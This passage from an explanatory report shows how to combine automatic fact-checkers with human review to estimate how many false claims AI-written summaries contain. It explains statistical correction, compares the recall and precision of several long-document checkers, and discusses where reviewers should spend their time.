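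Suppose a model calls 6% of a system's claims false. In a random sample of all the claims, the model calls 5% false and people call 8% false. The model's rate is three percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3%, or 9%.

This works even with a poor model, because the random sample measures the model's bias directly. It doesn't work if people judge only the flagged claims, because the model's bias is different on those claims. A targeted sample also works if you divide each difference by the claim's chance of selection, as before. In the example with 200 claims, this gives the same answers as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

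A very inaccurate model can add more noise than information. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a more general formula, in which a number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

error rate = λ × (model's rate on the unjudged claims) + (people's rate − λ × model's rate) on the sample

The estimate is the 8% from people's verdicts when λ = 0 and essentially the 9% from the simple version when λ = 1. The best λ depends on how closely the model's verdicts match people's, which can be measured in the sample.

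The saving has a simple form when the unjudged claims greatly outnumber the judged ones. If r is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's, then

share of human judgements saved ≈ r²

The model that flagged 20 claims in the earlier example has a correlation of 0.56 with the truth. On a large collection, it would save about 32% of the judgements needed for a given precision. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%.

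Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations that already had human scores. They used the human scores for 20 to 200 passages, hid those for another 800, and repeated this 1,000 times. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a measure that uses a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. With few human scores, however, the standard significance test could overstate significance.

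Gao and colleagues did not test summaries, and they leave open how well the method works on other tasks. The method also corrects the model only towards what people would have said, so errors that people overlook still bias the result.

### How well automatic checkers find false claims in long sources

How much targeting helps depends on the checker's recall (the share of false claims it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

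Automatic checkers did poorly in early tests on long sources. In early 2024, Kim and colleagues tested them on 723 claims from summaries of seven books. Annotators had called 69 of the claims unfaithful. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book as input, had an F1 score of 58 out of 100 on unfaithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the entire book and 25 with five retrieved passages. Many of Claude's mistakes involved claims about things other than story events, claims that required common sense, and mixed-up characters.

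Claude also scored zero on the unfaithful claims in its own summaries. This is weak evidence, because at its overall error rate there would have been only three or four such claims. Relying on a model to flag its own errors would still be unwise, since whatever caused an error during writing may also cause the model to miss it during checking.

In 2025, Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods on new summaries of books from the same collection. The books averaged 118,000 tokens each. Their own method, VeriTrail, is for summaries that a model writes in stages, by summarizing parts of a book and then merging the results. It looks for support in the text the model used to write the final summary, then traces the evidence back through the earlier stages to the book. It can stop after one "not fully supported" verdict or after several in a row.

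In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall. The last one applies the r² formula.

| Checker | False claims flagged | Flags that were right | Share of all claims flagged | Human judgements saved in a system estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 87% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 71% | 76% | 13% | 48% |
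| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 70% | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the entire book | 31% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the entire book | 18% | 68% | 4% | 9% |

The version of VeriTrail that flags claims more readily is better for finding errors. A person who checked only the claims it flagged would read about a quarter of all claims, including 87% of the false ones. The other version is better for estimates about the system as a whole because it raises far fewer false alarms.

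Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure of these differences. GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts matched the human labels on about 88% of claims, but a checker that accepted every claim would have matched them on about 86%.

These figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because the researchers reused many of the *FABLES* labels. VeriTrail also needs the intermediate summaries, which users of a commercial product may not have. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025.

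Newer models detect some types of error much better than others. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, GPT-5.2 found 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors about time. Claim lists can also lose the order of events, so a person should check the chronology regardless of what the model has flagged.

*SHAM-Bench* (2026) looked at hallucinations that prompted language models had missed entirely. GPT-5.4 attributed 14% of the missed passages to overgeneralisation, 11% to unsupported details, 7% to misattribution and 3% to subjective language. It considered the remaining 65% or so to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Apart from misattribution, the real misses were mostly subtle departures from the source, which are also easy for people to overlook.

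Longer sources make checking harder for programs too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors. Their F1 scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, were 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. All five scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, where a model wrote the errors on purpose, but below 0.7 on errors that models made naturally. A checker that performs well on planted errors may be much less useful on real summaries. The choice of model matters even with shorter texts. The weakest model that Zhang and colleagues used in *Averaging Bias* disagreed with a human annotator on up to 29% of sentences, about twice the rate of the best one.

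Checkers may also be least accurate on the most important claims. All six models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same is true of summaries, an unflagged claim at level 5 deserves less trust than an unflagged background detail. This is a good reason to use quotas for importance as well as weights for risk.

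### How useful the flags were in DeepFact

Huang and colleagues used SmolAgents, a web-searching agent running on GPT-4.1, as their risk checker. They report that it was 69% accurate on their test claims, with 58% precision and 87% recall. They say the precision and recall are for supported claims, but those figures are consistent with the accuracy only if they are for unsupported claims.

On that reading, the agent flagged about 61% of the test claims. Of the flagged claims, 58% were unsupported, compared with 14% of the rest. The flags helped identify unsupported claims, but a reviewer who followed all of them would still have had to check most of the claims. The test set isn't typical, since it included planted errors and was weighted towards claims that this agent had flagged. The experts had also seen the agent's reasons before they settled on the final labels.

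A risk check has to cover every claim, including those nobody will review. The agent cost about $0.62 per claim, or $186 for a report with 300 claims. Experts cost far more, at about $30 an hour for claims that can take hours each. But for Krishna and colleagues' story summaries, a human judgement cost about 18 cents, less than the agent would have cost. Checking a claim against one document, though, should be much cheaper than searching the web.

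Checking claims in groups also lowers the cost. The project's checker, DeepFact-Eval, was 83% accurate at $1.16 per claim when it checked claims one at a time. In groups of ten, it was 76% accurate at $0.21. The cheaper version may well be accurate enough for deciding which claims people should review.

### Sending people the labels most likely to be wrong

Even a checker that raises many false alarms can save work if it is usually right when it accepts a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, an automatic checker that compares claims with web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from AI-written answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected.

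The two agreed on only 78% of the claims, so these figures leave out many of the harder ones. Some of the wrong rejections probably occurred because the search didn't find a page that supported a true claim. That should happen less often when the checker has the complete source document.

Suppose the same rates apply to 1,000 claims, of which the checker rejects 100. The rejected claims would include 65 false ones, and the accepted claims another 27. A reviewer would find a false claim about every 1.5 checks among the rejected claims and about every 33 checks among the accepted ones. The reviewer should check the rejected claims first, but they contain only 71% of the errors.

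In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o search the web and label claims from AI-written answers as true, false or unverifiable. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its other labels were right only about 40% of the time. People then reviewed every claim labelled false or unverifiable, which raised the accuracy of the labels on one part of the collection from 78% to 91%.

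These percentages imply that people reviewed only about a quarter of the claims and that most of the remaining mistakes were in the claims nobody reviewed. If 10% of the "true" labels were wrong, those errors would account for about 7.6 of the remaining 9 percentage points. A second review of the same claims would therefore have fixed few of the remaining mistakes, and checking a random sample of the "true" labels would have been a better use of extra time.

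Reviewers who know that a model has flagged a claim may simply agree with the model, as some of the freelancers in the *STORYSUMM* project did. To reduce this risk, a project can mix flagged and unflagged claims and hide the model's verdicts until the reviewer has answered.

The same approach can speed up the review of a single summary. Suppose one of a summary's 24 claims is false, and a checker performs as well as the version of VeriTrail that flags more claims. It would flag about five claims, with an 87% chance of including the false one, compared with 21% for five claims chosen at random. Based on the earlier times for a 5,200-word story, a reviewer would need about 32 minutes to check five claims and 45 to check all 24. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the false claims they read, they would have a 52% chance of catching the error by checking the flagged claims and a 60% chance by checking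 them all.

That is a good result for 13 minutes less work, but the model would leave about one false claim in eight unflagged, and the share could be much higher for errors about time. The reviewer should also check any critical claim, such as a drug dose, that the model hasn't flagged.
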